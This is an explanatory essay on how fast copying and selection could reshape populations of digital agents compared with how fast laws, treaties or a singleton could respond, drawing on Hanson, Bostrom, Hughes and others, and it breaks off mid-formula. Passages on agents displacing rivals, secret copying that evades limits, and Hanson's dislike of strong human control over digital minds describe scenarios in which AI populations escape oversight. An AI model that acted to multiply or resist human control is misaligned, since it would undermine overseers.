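# How fast selection could act on digital agents, compared with how fast institutions can respond

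## Copying, selection and response: the speeds to be compared

A digital agent is a program that acts toward goals and that anyone with the file can copy. The AI systems that now write software and carry out tasks online are digital agents. An upload, a software emulation of a particular human brain, would also be a digital agent, but nobody has built one. Copying a digital agent takes minutes if a computer is free to run it. Passing a law usually takes months or years, though a legislature can do it within days in an emergency. A treaty can take decades.

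That mismatch has worried several writers since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described uploads copying themselves until wages fell close to the least that any of them would accept. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control such competition. Both works raise the question of whether competition could push digital agents' earnings down to their running costs before any stabilizing arrangement takes hold. A stabilizing arrangement here means any law, treaty, alliance or dominant power that can limit copying or change which types of agent multiply.

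Discussions of evolution "at software speed" tend to conflate three processes: growth, selection and the arrival of new types. In growth, copies multiply until they reach the hardware limit, which is the number of agents that existing computers can run at once. Growth does not require variety, because copies of a single program can fill a data centre. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some heritable types leave more copies than others. It requires at least two types and can continue while the total number of agents stays constant. New types arise through a programmer's edit, a training run or an agent's redesign of itself.

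Biologists have a standard way to separate selection from novelty, the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, applies to AI systems that design their own successors:

change in the average of a trait = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, f is the number of successors a type leaves, f̄ is the average of f, and z′ is the trait's expected value among a type's successors. The covariance measures selection, which raises the trait's average if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The remaining term measures how far successors differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more successors. In Harris's model, humans set f by deciding which programs get computing power, while the AI systems determine z′ by what they design. So a government that firmly controlled computing power would control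 selection but not what the AI systems design.

### The Malthusian equilibrium

The feared process ends in a Malthusian state, named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population growth cancels out gains in living standards. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* explains the mechanism using a farming society. When more farmers work the same land, each produces less on average. The population grows when average output is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so output per farmer returns to subsistence. In the textbook's diagram, the population settles at 1,500 farmers producing 500 kilograms of grain each. Better ploughs would raise incomes only until the population grew enough to bring them back down.

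Most of the world has left this trap. Bostrom explains that average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. In its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*, the International Monetary Fund projected growth in world output of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027. Population grows by roughly 1 percent a year, which leaves about 2 percent for higher incomes. Population growth is limited because people in rich countries want few children and because a child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Copying removes that delay, but it doesn't by itself change how many copies are wanted, which depends on who makes the decision and what they gain by it.

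For software, a subsistence wage just covers hardware, energy and upkeep. In a Malthusian equilibrium, the population has grown until the typical agent earns only that wage. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe how builders reach this state by adding machines, and minds to run on them, until pay falls to the cost of one more mind. A human might starve on that wage, because food and housing cost more than electricity and chips.

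Incomes could fall within days if uploads copied themselves as fast as possible. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less, while an economy growing at 3.1 percent a year expands by less than a hundredth of a percent a day. The extra workers would raise output, but even at ten times that growth rate, the economy would expand by less than a tenth of a percent a day. Output would therefore have little chance of keeping up while the population kept doubling.

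However, doubling lasts only while idle machines remain. Hanson argued in 1994 that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies, if someone would pay for them. Once the idle machines are in use, the population grows at the pace of chip factories and power stations, over months and years.

Scarce hardware also affects when wages fall to subsistence. Suppose every machine is busy and an agent can still earn twice what its machine costs to build and power. The machine's owner can charge most of the difference as rent, because some other agent would pay it. An agent that rents would therefore already be living at subsistence, long before new construction brought hardware prices down to cost. (Today's AI systems own nothing, so the nearest equivalent is the profit their operators make on each running copy.) Subsistence could in principle arrive with the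 first shortage of machines, and the far larger population that Shulman and Bostrom have in mind would come later.

### How long growth and selection take

If N agents are running and the hardware limit is K, growth to the limit takes log₂(K/N) doublings. One agent would need a little over 23 doublings to reach a limit of ten million, which takes about a day at one doubling an hour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematics problem. Starting from that number, growth to ten million would take ten hours. Raising the limit adds little delay, since ten times as much hardware adds only 3.3 doublings. The formula may overstate the time for software, because a server can send one stored file to thousands of machines at once.

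Selection is another matter. Take a rare type whose numbers stand at a ratio z to those of its rival, and let its growth advantage s be how much faster it multiplies per generation. Each generation multiplies the ratio by 1 + s, so after t generations it is z(1 + s)ᵗ. Setting that equal to 1 gives the takeover time, the number of generations the rare type needs to become as common as its rival:

t = ln(1/z) / ln(1 + s)

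A type that starts at one in a million with a 1 percent advantage needs about 1,390 generations. What that means on a calendar depends on the length of a generation:

| Growth advantage | Generations needed | One an hour | One a day | One every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 58 days | 3.8 years | 35,000 years |
| 10% | 145 | 6 days | 145 days | 3,600 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 hours | 20 days | 500 years |

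The bottom row shows a type that leaves twice as many copies as its rival, as could happen if customers abandon one product for another. A type's initial rarity affects the wait much less than the size of its advantage does. Starting at one in a billion makes the wait 50 percent longer, whereas raising the advantage from 1 to 10 percent cuts it by 90 percent.

The formula assumes that the advantage stays constant. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, shows that the ratio of two types grows exponentially only if neither crowding nor contact between the types alters their relative growth. Chance also matters, because a type that makes up one in a million of a population of ten million has only ten copies, and a single server failure could destroy them all. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI populations that suffer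 random shocks. They prove that the expected takeover time in their model is at least the time given by the simple formula, which is the logarithm of the initial disadvantage divided by the difference in growth rates.

### Copying time and generation time

In the table, "one generation an hour" means that successors replace the running agents every hour. This generation time differs from copying time, which is how long it takes to make one working copy when hardware is free. The two can be close when plenty of machines are idle. If no machines are idle, a new copy can start only when an old one stops, so the pace depends on how often somebody reassigns computing power.

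If operators reassign a tenth of their machines each day to the agents that did best, the average agent runs for ten days and 1,390 generations take 38 years. If they reassign every machine every hour, the same number of generations takes 58 days, even though copying an agent could take one minute in both cases.

Room to grow also limits how many generations bacteria in a flask go through. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, kept 48 populations of *E. coli* for 150 days, moving a sample of each into fresh medium daily. These bacteria double about once an hour but stop when the glucose runs out, so the number of generations depended on how much each transfer diluted the culture. Twofold dilution allowed one doubling a day, eightfold three, hundredfold about 6.6 and thousandfold about ten. Over the whole experiment,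 that made 150 generations under twofold dilution and 1,500 under thousandfold, with the same copying time. Beneficial mutations also began to spread earlier in the populations with more room to grow. By the formula above, a one-in-a-million type with a 1 percent advantage would make up half the population after 139 days under thousandfold dilution and 1,390 days under twofold.

The twofold treatment exerted a different kind of selection pressure from the others, so the pace of turnover can affect both which types succeed and how soon.

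Selection can stop when a population is full. In one of Chevin's simulations, a mutant multiplies by 1.09 per generation against 1.08 for the ordinary type, and both have the same population limit of 100,000. The mutant's share grows while there is room, but its advantage fades to zero as the total nears the limit. A digital agent whose only advantage was fast copying would similarly lose it once every machine was busy. To keep spreading, it would have to be better at holding a machine or at getting the next free one.

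*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) claims that several AI generations could fit into minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Over eighty years, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every two and a half seconds. Copying might be that fast, but fast copying does not guarantee equally fast selection. For selection to act every few seconds, operators or the agents themselves would have to replace the whole running population in that time, according to some heritable difference.

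*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model during training, as the most salient selection pressure on the most powerful systems. It adds that replacement by developers and users after release could matter more in future. If replacement follows product releases, a generation lasts weeks or months. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to expect generations to become shorter. An operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully trained copy of the newest edition, and would have an incentive to do this often if the new copy could earn more from the same hardware. In this sense, the generation time of digital agents depends on economic incentives, and people can change it.

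### Where new types come from

Neither formula includes the time before a new type first appears. At z = 0 the takeover time is infinite, and Lo and Zhao likewise note that selection in their model cannot introduce a behaviour that no individual carries. Learning and search can introduce one, if agents pass on what they have acquired.

Izutsu and colleagues used simulations to show how much this wait can matter. In one set, helpful mutations arose only about once every 200 daily transfers, and chance wiped out most of them. After 1,500 transfers, most of the simulated populations had not improved. When the researchers raised the mutation rate to the level estimated for real *E. coli*, every population had at least one surviving improvement by the same point. The delay then came mostly from the time improvements took to spread, because several improved lineages competed and slowed one another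 down.

It is hard to say which of these cases digital agents would resemble. Copying errors should supply almost no variation, since a computer can check a copy against the original before running it, as Bostrom notes for uploads. He doubts that this would keep a population uniform, because minds also change through learning, enhancement and the recombination of parts. Harris goes further for self-designing AI, where a successor may have little in common with its parent after one generation. Such new variants can have a large growth advantage, which would put them in the lower rows of the table. How often they appear depends on who designs them and how hard the design problem is, and we can infer very little about either from copying speed.

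### Response time

An institution's response time runs from the start of a change to an enforced reaction. It includes noticing the change, deciding what to do and enforcing the decision, and these three parts can differ greatly in length.

A takeover is harder to notice than the smooth curves suggest, because the spreading type is still rare for most of the time it takes. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes this point about drug resistance and similar traits. In the example of a one-in-a-million type with a 1 percent advantage, some 925 of the 1,390 generations pass before there is one such agent for every hundred of its rival. An observer who notices it then has about 460 generations before the two types are equal in number. That is 19 days at one generation an hour, and 15 months at one a day. If machines change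 hands every ten days, it is more than twelve years, which is long enough for a legislature to act and perhaps for states to agree a treaty.

Deciding ranges from an engineer's judgement to a vote in parliament. Enforcing means stopping the copies, which is quick if they all run in one company's data centre and slow if they are spread across countries that disagree about whether to stop them.

An institution that makes a rule in advance skips the middle step, deciding what to do. For example, if a cloud provider caps each customer at a thousand running agents, its software refuses the next copy as soon as it is requested. Only a rule like this could hold back growth that fills the available hardware in a day. Slower methods may be fast enough to respond to selection, depending on the generation time.

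An obvious weakness of advance rules is that rule-makers must know what to specify. A cap on numbers requires little such knowledge, because it applies to agents of any design. But a rule about which types may run must describe those types, and a redesigned successor may not fit the description.

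## Hanson's upload economy: copying until wages reach subsistence

*If Uploads Come First* examines what happens if nobody limits copying. Hanson assumed that human-level AI would be very hard to write, and that engineers would first learn to scan a brain and simulate it piece by piece, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. AI has instead advanced faster than brain simulation, but the economics still applies to any worker that someone can copy, and Hanson now extends it to AI. One difference is that Hanson's uploads choose for themselves whether to copy, whereas companies decide how many copies of today's AI systems to run.

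### The decision to copy

Hanson considers an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay to copy her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy must start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it might if legal work paid enough for some minimum standard of living.

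A lender can advance the price of a new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages, so it doesn't need a benefactor. If pay is far enough above its minimum, the copy will be glad to exist despite starting life in debt. Hanson also considers the original's preferences, since she may enjoy the company of copies but dislike competing with them for work. These factors set a minimum expected income for making another copy, and she keeps copying while pay stays above it.

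Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their pay down. Uploads that insist on higher pay stop copying themselves early, and those that will accept less continue until pay is close to the lowest that any upload in the trade will accept. Most uploads could refuse to copy themselves without changing this result, because copies of a few willing ones can fill the trade. Hanson assumes only that there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages high. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the profession could be copies of one person.

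The same reasoning applies to trades in which no upload is trained. If pay exceeds an upload's minimum by more than the cost of learning the trade, a lender has reason to finance a copy that will learn it.

Hanson expected some obstacles. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so programmers would face competition sooner than janitors. People learn most jobs from their co-workers, so the first uploads would have to learn from humans working at human speed. A large family of copies might also lack the variety of thought that creative work needs.

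Some families might limit their own numbers to recover the cost of training, much as a software company charges more for a program than another copy costs to make. This would be an exception to subsistence pay, because a family with a unique skill could keep its pay above running costs until a rival family learned the skill.

### Selection among the first uploads

At this stage, wages have fallen only to the lowest wage that anyone in the population will accept, which could be well above the cost of running an upload. Hanson calls this a values limit. He thinks few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages, so the population's values would have to change before wages could fall that far.

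Such selection is slow in humans. Hanson notes that the last few centuries of rising wealth span only about a dozen generations. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century, yet he still describes such groups as small minorities that might eventually dominate.

Uploads could change much faster, partly because selection would not have to wait for a mutation. People already differ in how low a wage they would accept, and the first uploads would include some who value life even when it is hard. As wages fell, only those uploads would keep making copies. Hanson concludes that the values of the few initial uploads willing to work for the least would soon dominate. In the takeover formula, the starting ratio z is therefore above zero from the first day, and the growth advantage is large because the rivals have stopped multiplying. Copies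 also inherit their parent's values far more reliably than children do.

Investors would speed up selection by choosing whom to finance. Lenders who fund a new brain and body want to be repaid, so Hanson expected them to seek capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. Selection could therefore start before the first copy, when investors decide whose brain to scan. Hanson also considered cruder methods, such as altering a mind with the equivalent of drugs or torture and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point. He did not advocate these methods and suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

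Once the most willing of the first uploads had taken over, change would slow down and depend on how far values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Hanson gives no rate for either.

Because copies cost money, Hanson expected that over many generations the largest lineage would be the one that earned the highest return on everything it spent, including copies, new skills and leisure. He did not expect selection to favour a love of copying for its own sake, because uploads who copied wildly would become more numerous for a while, then lose out in both wealth and numbers. Uploads who were reluctant to copy would end up with a shrinking share of total wealth. Hanson therefore expected uploads to give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute proportionally to long-term productivity, but not to become as poor as possible.

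Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a copy could attempt a venture that might pay off hugely but would probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its brain and body. A copy who regards losing them as death may decline, but Hanson expected selection to favor copies who regard it as little worse than forgetting a drunken party, and so may accept.

Hanson's argument is about the long run. Wild copiers could fill the available machines and depress wages before their money ran out, and we can't tell from it how long that phase would last.

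### How fast wages would fall

In 1998 the writer Damien Broderick objected that the outcome must depend on the technology, since an upload might need an expensive supercomputer or fit into something the size of a grain of sand. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: overpopulation - more*, an online mailing-list message, that such details affect the size of the hardware, the initial number of uploads and perhaps their speed, but not the prediction of subsistence wages. He argued that once the population can physically grow fast enough, other things determine its actual growth rate, so raising the physical limit further makes no difference.

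That is a sound point about the end state. To know when wages would reach subsistence, we need to know what the "other things" are and how fast they change.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models an economy in which computers can eventually do any human job. Output depends on its inputs as follows:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the combined labour of humans and machine minds, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine minds, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors add machine minds until a worker's wage equals the yearly cost of owning the computer that could do the same work:

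wage = P × (i + d)

P is the price of the computer, i is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. The last term is a cost because the owner's machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If i and d stay constant, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices.

In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, so wages do too. Annual growth in world output rises from 4.3 to 45 percent, so output doubles in 18 months instead of 16 years. These figures imply that the number of machine minds doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so output per mind falls. Humans could still become much richer if they owned a fixed share of the capital.

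Wages fall differently in this model than in the 1994 essay. Machine minds earn only the cost of their hardware from the start, and that cost then declines. The initial drop to subsistence takes no time because Hanson assumes that factories can produce any form of capital instantly. The model therefore describes growth in an economy that is already Malthusian, and can't be used to estimate how long an economy would take to reach that state.

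Other versions of the model slow the change somewhat. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and human wages can keep rising. If computers take over one type of job at a time, their share of job types might rise from a quarter to three quarters in four years, assuming output per person grows rapidly and computer prices halve every two years.

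To show that 45 percent growth was not absurd, Hanson cited his own projection from past growth, which put the median date for a shift to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025. He warned that the projection was very uncertain. The shift has not happened so far.

### A worked example with limited hardware

To estimate how long the first drop in wages would take, we need to know how pay changes with the number of workers. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard rule: if technology and capital stay fixed, pay is proportional to Lᵃ⁻¹, where L is the number of workers and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is one half, pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the number of workers halves each worker's pay.

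If uploads at first earn 50 times what they cost to run, their number must grow by a factor of 50 squared, or 2,500, before wages fall to that cost. That takes 11.3 doublings. The table shows how long this would take at two speeds, with two other values of a for comparison.

| Value of a | Increase in workers needed | Doublings | One doubling an hour | One every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
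| 0.25 | 184-fold | 7.5 | 7.5 hours | 5.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2,500-fold | 11.3 | 11.3 hours | 8.5 years |
| 0.75 | 6.25 million-fold | 22.6 | 22.6 hours | 17 years |

The hourly column applies only if enough idle machines already exist. If somebody has to build them, the number of uploads grows only as fast as the hardware, which for AI chips has recently meant doubling about every nine months. Wages then take years to fall, even though an upload can still copy itself in an hour. In the middle row, cutting the copying time from an hour to a minute would save less than half a day if the machines already exist, and almost nothing if they have to be built.

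Technology and capital would not stay fixed. Barnett argues that AI workers could speed up invention and construction enough to keep wages steady or rising for years. In the middle row, hardware that doubles every nine months lowers pay by about 37 percent a year. If invention and new capital raised pay by 10 percent a year at any given number of workers, pay would take nearly 11 years to fall to cost instead of 8.5. To prevent any fall, they would have to raise pay by about 59 percent a year.

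Barnett doubts that invention can offset the effect forever, because technology has physical limits and some inputs, such as land and energy, are scarce. His personal guess is that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Living standards would not necessarily fall that far, since people could also live on dividends or welfare.

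The example so far assumes that uploads keep their pay. But the owners of scarce machines can charge nearly all the surplus as rent, so copies that rent their machines would live at subsistence from the start, and the fall over 8.5 years would be in the owners' income. An upload that owned its machine would keep the surplus, but as income from the machine rather than as wages.

Rents also affect how soon selection begins. Suppose a thousand uploads each rent one machine, and one upload will work for its running cost while the others insist on keeping ten times as much. That upload can outbid the others at once, long before ordinary wages have fallen. If leases last an hour and its copies double the number of machines they rent with each new lease, they occupy nearly all the machines after ten hours. If existing tenants can stay as long as they like, the copies can move only into new machines.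 In that case, if the number of machines doubles every nine months, the copies make up half the population after nine months and 99 percent after about five years. The lease terms account for this difference, and ordinary law can set them.

### Hanson's case against limits on copying

Hanson expected voters to react strongly to wage competition from "machine-people" and thought governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying. He argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway, so a ban would only delay them. Even with a world government, people might copy uploads in secret.

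If politicians delayed uploading, the change could also be more abrupt, because computers would keep improving and copies would be cheaper and faster when they arrived. Hanson thought this would give the first few uploads a bigger head start over latecomers and raise the risk of military and social instability. In the worked example, pay could fall to running cost in half a day instead of 8.5 years if the world has 2,500 times as many suitable machines as uploads when a ban ends. The argument is much weaker against a limit on the hardware itself, because fewer machines would pile up during the delay.

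Hanson's alternative was to allow copying and tax it. Uploads would reduce the value of human labour but increase total wealth, so governments could compensate those who lost out and leave almost everyone better off. Non-uploads who owned shares in companies that lent to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. Hanson acknowledged that political systems often fail to find such deals, and that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. He also warned against especially heavy upload taxes and against treating uploads as property, because segregated groups are more likely to revolt.

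The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book. When Hanson and Hughes (2006) debated it by email, Hughes objected that Hanson treated selection as outside political control. He argued that governments already influence wages through minimum-wage and safety laws, and could also change what selection rewards. For example, a law could require uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on unpaid personal enrichment, so that an upload would gain nothing from being willing to work nonstop. Hughes also favoured limits on upload reproduction, arguing that only existing people have rights, and wanted governments to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks.

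Hanson replied that any policy that kept upload pay far above the cost of an upload would prevent most uploads from existing, whether or not anyone called it population control. Hughes accepted this, and compared such laws to compulsory schooling, which removed much of the economic incentive to have children. They disagreed about whether preventing those uploads was a loss. Hanson thought that creating lives worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of them counts against a policy, though not decisively.

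Enforcement was the harder problem. Hanson imagined that hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and that the legal wage is $100. A business with 10,000 employees would cost $1 million a year to run legally. An owner who secretly made 10,000 copies of himself would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product must have needed. Countries would also have to eliminate "free wage zones", which Hanson said would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

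Hughes answered the enforcement problem by saying that monitoring gets cheaper too. Police can't afford to catch every speeding driver, but trackers in cars could make fines automatic, leaving voters to decide how strict the limit should be. Hanson doubted that regulation could hold upload pay above about ten times its unregulated level, but that still leaves room for quite a lot of policy. Hughes's 30 percent rule would raise the cost of an hour of paid work by about 43 percent, which gives an employer much less reason to cheat than a hundredfold gap does.

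The kind of hardware matters more for limiting copying than it did in the 1998 exchange. Wages may fall to subsistence whether an upload needs a supercomputer or a device the size of a grain of sand, but inspectors could find a supercomputer far more easily. A limit on copying would be most practical early on, while uploads still needed large and expensive machines.

### Selection as a remedy for cultural drift

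In the debate, Hanson described the 1994 paper as mainly a forecast. It began with light regulation because economists usually start with the simplest case, and he said he remained open to regulation. In recent blog posts, he goes further and welcomes strong selection among digital minds.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that the world's cultures now change faster from within, vary less and face weaker selection than they did centuries ago, so their norms may be drifting away from what keeps a society going. He sees falling fertility as one consequence, and expects it to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. Digital minds could solve the population problem. People could make them faster than the economy could grow, so wages would quickly fall to subsistence "if regulation allows that". Digital minds would then face much stronger selection, because poverty,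 disease and war could destroy failing cultures, as they did among our ancestors.

According to the 2026 post *AI is Acceleration*, we should expect wages to return to subsistence even without AI, once any technology lets population grow faster than wealth. AI would make this happen sooner, and human wages would fall to AI's subsistence level, which is well below that of humans. Hanson advises people to insure against sudden job loss.

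In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that people will let market competition shape AI cultures more freely than they let it shape their own. He thinks people who love AIs too much might prevent this by shielding them from competition with rights and protections, and people who fear AIs might prevent it by passing laws that tie them to human culture. He considers strong human control over digital minds a neglected downside of AI safety work.

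The argument assumes that competition for income produces healthy cultures. One reader commented under the post that Hanson was conflating several meanings of "adaptive". An AI that earns its owner a profit gets copied, but that doesn't show that its culture is good for humans or even that it would last. Hanson's 1994 forecast gives some grounds for the same doubt, because the selection it describes favours whatever yields the best long-term financial return and removes pleasures that don't pay for themselves. Someone who values those pleasures could accept everything Hanson says about drift and still regard this remedy as a loss.

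Hughes has moved towards tighter control. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes still defends gradual, democratic human enhancement, but opposes creating "completely alien machine minds" and calls for a strict immigration policy for them.

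## Bostrom's proposal: one coordinating power to control selection

Hanson and Hughes agreed that no country could keep upload wages high on its own, because copying would continue wherever the rules were looser. *The Future of Human Evolution* had already addressed that problem. Bostrom accepts that free copying would push uploads' incomes down to subsistence, and asks how competition would then affect the minds and who could stop it.

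Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to expect competition to end well, though he doesn't predict that it will end badly. He argues that if it is heading toward a bad outcome, only a singleton, a single coordinating power, could prevent it.

### Present incomes as a temporary exception

People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs. Few do, because humans evolved to want sex and children to raise, and mostly don't care how many descendants they have. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. Cultures that favour large families might spread sooner than genes for these traits.

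Humans would need many generations to multiply until they had only enough to subsist. Uploads could multiply much faster, and Bostrom concludes that if nobody limited their copying, the fall to subsistence could be almost instantaneous. A government that promised every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Even settling space would not help for long. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources roughly in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. Between its first year and its twentieth, its resources would grow 400-fold, while a population that doubled every year would grow more than 500,000-fold.

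"Almost instantaneous" is too strong unless many machines are idle or their owners charge the full scarcity rent. Sixteen years later, Shulman and Bostrom chose a longer timescale, arguing that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within part of one lifetime.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove what makes life valuable. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload might start by buying arithmetic from a specialist firm, then buy its language skills, and finally pay a firm to make its personal decisions. Uploads that still do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, gradually lose ground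 to more efficient rivals. The economy could end up very rich but consist only of modules and huge assemblies of modules, none of them conscious, so nobody would benefit from the wealth.

This would not happen if modules had to fit one another so closely that whole minds remained the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

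In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Friendship, jokes, art and sport helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but the most successful minds of the future might spend all their time on drudgery, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom doubts that the need to signal ability would preserve much apparently wasteful behaviour, such as writing poetry, among uploads. Evolution has tolerated a great deal of such behaviour, which gives some reason for hope, and biologists often explain it as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, and perhaps only a capable upload could spare the resources to write poetry. But many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, just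 as lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. And the displays that survived might be worthless, like the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

Bostrom repeated the point about auditing in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's discussion of part of the book, one commenter asked why men don't already court women with audited accounts. Another replied that the first man to try it would look weird, which would itself be a bad signal. Old displays may therefore persist after a cheaper substitute appears, though probably for less time if competition is intense.

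### Losing everything or losing ground

Bostrom calls minds "eudaemonic agents" if they keep their consciousness and their interests outside work. More efficient competitors could take their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left. Or eudaemonic agents could remain as numerous as before while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about the minds that already exist might find the second outcome tolerable.

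The takeover formula measures only the second kind of loss. When a rival type catches up, the original agents may still have everything they started with, but whether they keep it depends on property rights.

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* explains how property could keep some groups above subsistence. Suppose several clans of digital minds each own some capital. One copies its members without limit until they are so poor that its numbers can grow only as fast as its wealth. Another copies its members more slowly than its capital grows, so each member becomes richer. The poverty stays within the first clan unless a government takes wealth from the second to support the first clan's copies. According to *Superintelligence 17*, containing the poverty requires new minds to receive their resources from their parents rather than from a common pool. Courts could enforce this rule without limiting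 the number of copies.

In the 2004 essay, Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that property rights and free markets would be enough. The more efficient types might steal, persuade governments to pass laws in their favour, or claim unowned resources in space. Some eudaemonic agents might change their values or produce copies with different ones, and their numbers would fall unless as many agents changed in the other direction. Finally, even if a million people all wanted eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for it.

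### Preventing unwanted types from arising

One remedy would be to prevent any fitness-maximising type from appearing. Digital copying seems well suited to this, because copying errors are easy to catch. Engineers might also encrypt a self-copying machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. If every copy matches its parent, selection seems to have no new variants to favour.

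The first of Bostrom's two answers is that the variants already exist. Some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to multiply. Perfect copying would preserve their character as faithfully as anyone else's, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. In the Price equation, perfect copying can bring the difference between parents and successors to zero, but it does not change the covariance term, which measures selection.

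The other answer is that copies go on changing after they are made, in ways that may be impossible to predict. A society could rule out surprises only by banning experiments, enhancement and social reform. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

Bostrom sees some use for prevention. For example, an upload that planned to change itself could first make a copy and give it the power to reverse the change within a set period if the result seemed worse. This could slow value drift among uploads that want to keep their values, but it wouldn't restrain anyone else. He also thinks laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values might make sense, because lawmakers can foresee a specific harm.

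### Changing which types multiply

Bostrom's preferred remedy is to change the fitness function, which relates a type's traits to the number of copies it leaves. He rejects the complaint that this would protect the weak, arguing that a society's laws and customs already help determine which types are strong.

A ban on outsourcing would be simple but expensive, because outsourcing is often the cheapest way to get work done. Bostrom suggests taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that firms would still outsource the tasks where they gain most. Suppose an outsourcing mind earns 110 for every 100 that a whole mind earns, and both cost the same to run. A tax of about 9 percent on the outsourcer's earnings would remove its advantage, and a higher tax would make selection favour the whole mind.

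This kind of tax doesn't require anyone to foresee every dangerous type of agent or eliminate existing ones. Bostrom expects many non-eudaemonic agents to be harmless or useful. Robots without feelings, for instance, might create more resources than they use. The tax needs to restrain only agents that would shrink the space left for eudaemonic minds. However, tax officials would have to decide which assemblies of modules still count as whole minds, and owners would have a strong incentive to design assemblies that narrowly avoided the tax.

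### Why the power must have no rivals

If one country taxed its most productive minds, a country without the tax would grow faster. The tax might stop selection between types inside the first country, but selection between the two countries would take its place. Bostrom argues that in the long run the first country would become marginal, disappear or abandon its policy. A country could avoid this only if its policy also made it as productive as possible, which a subsidy for unprofitable activities would not do.

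A singleton has no competitors that could overtake it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, because it could intervene later if one turned out to be dangerous.

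Hughes, for example, proposes a rule that uploads spend 30 percent of their time on personal enrichment. A singleton could impose this rule everywhere without falling behind competitors. One country acting alone would have to accept slower growth, and it is unclear how long it could sustain that.

### How long a head start lasts

Bostrom warns that the long run "may actually be quite short" when reproduction is rapid, but gives no figures. Suppose a coalition that restrains competition holds 90 percent of the world's resources and its rivals hold 10 percent. The coalition starts nine times as large. If its growth rate is lower by a constant amount d, its rivals draw level after:

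t = ln(9) / d

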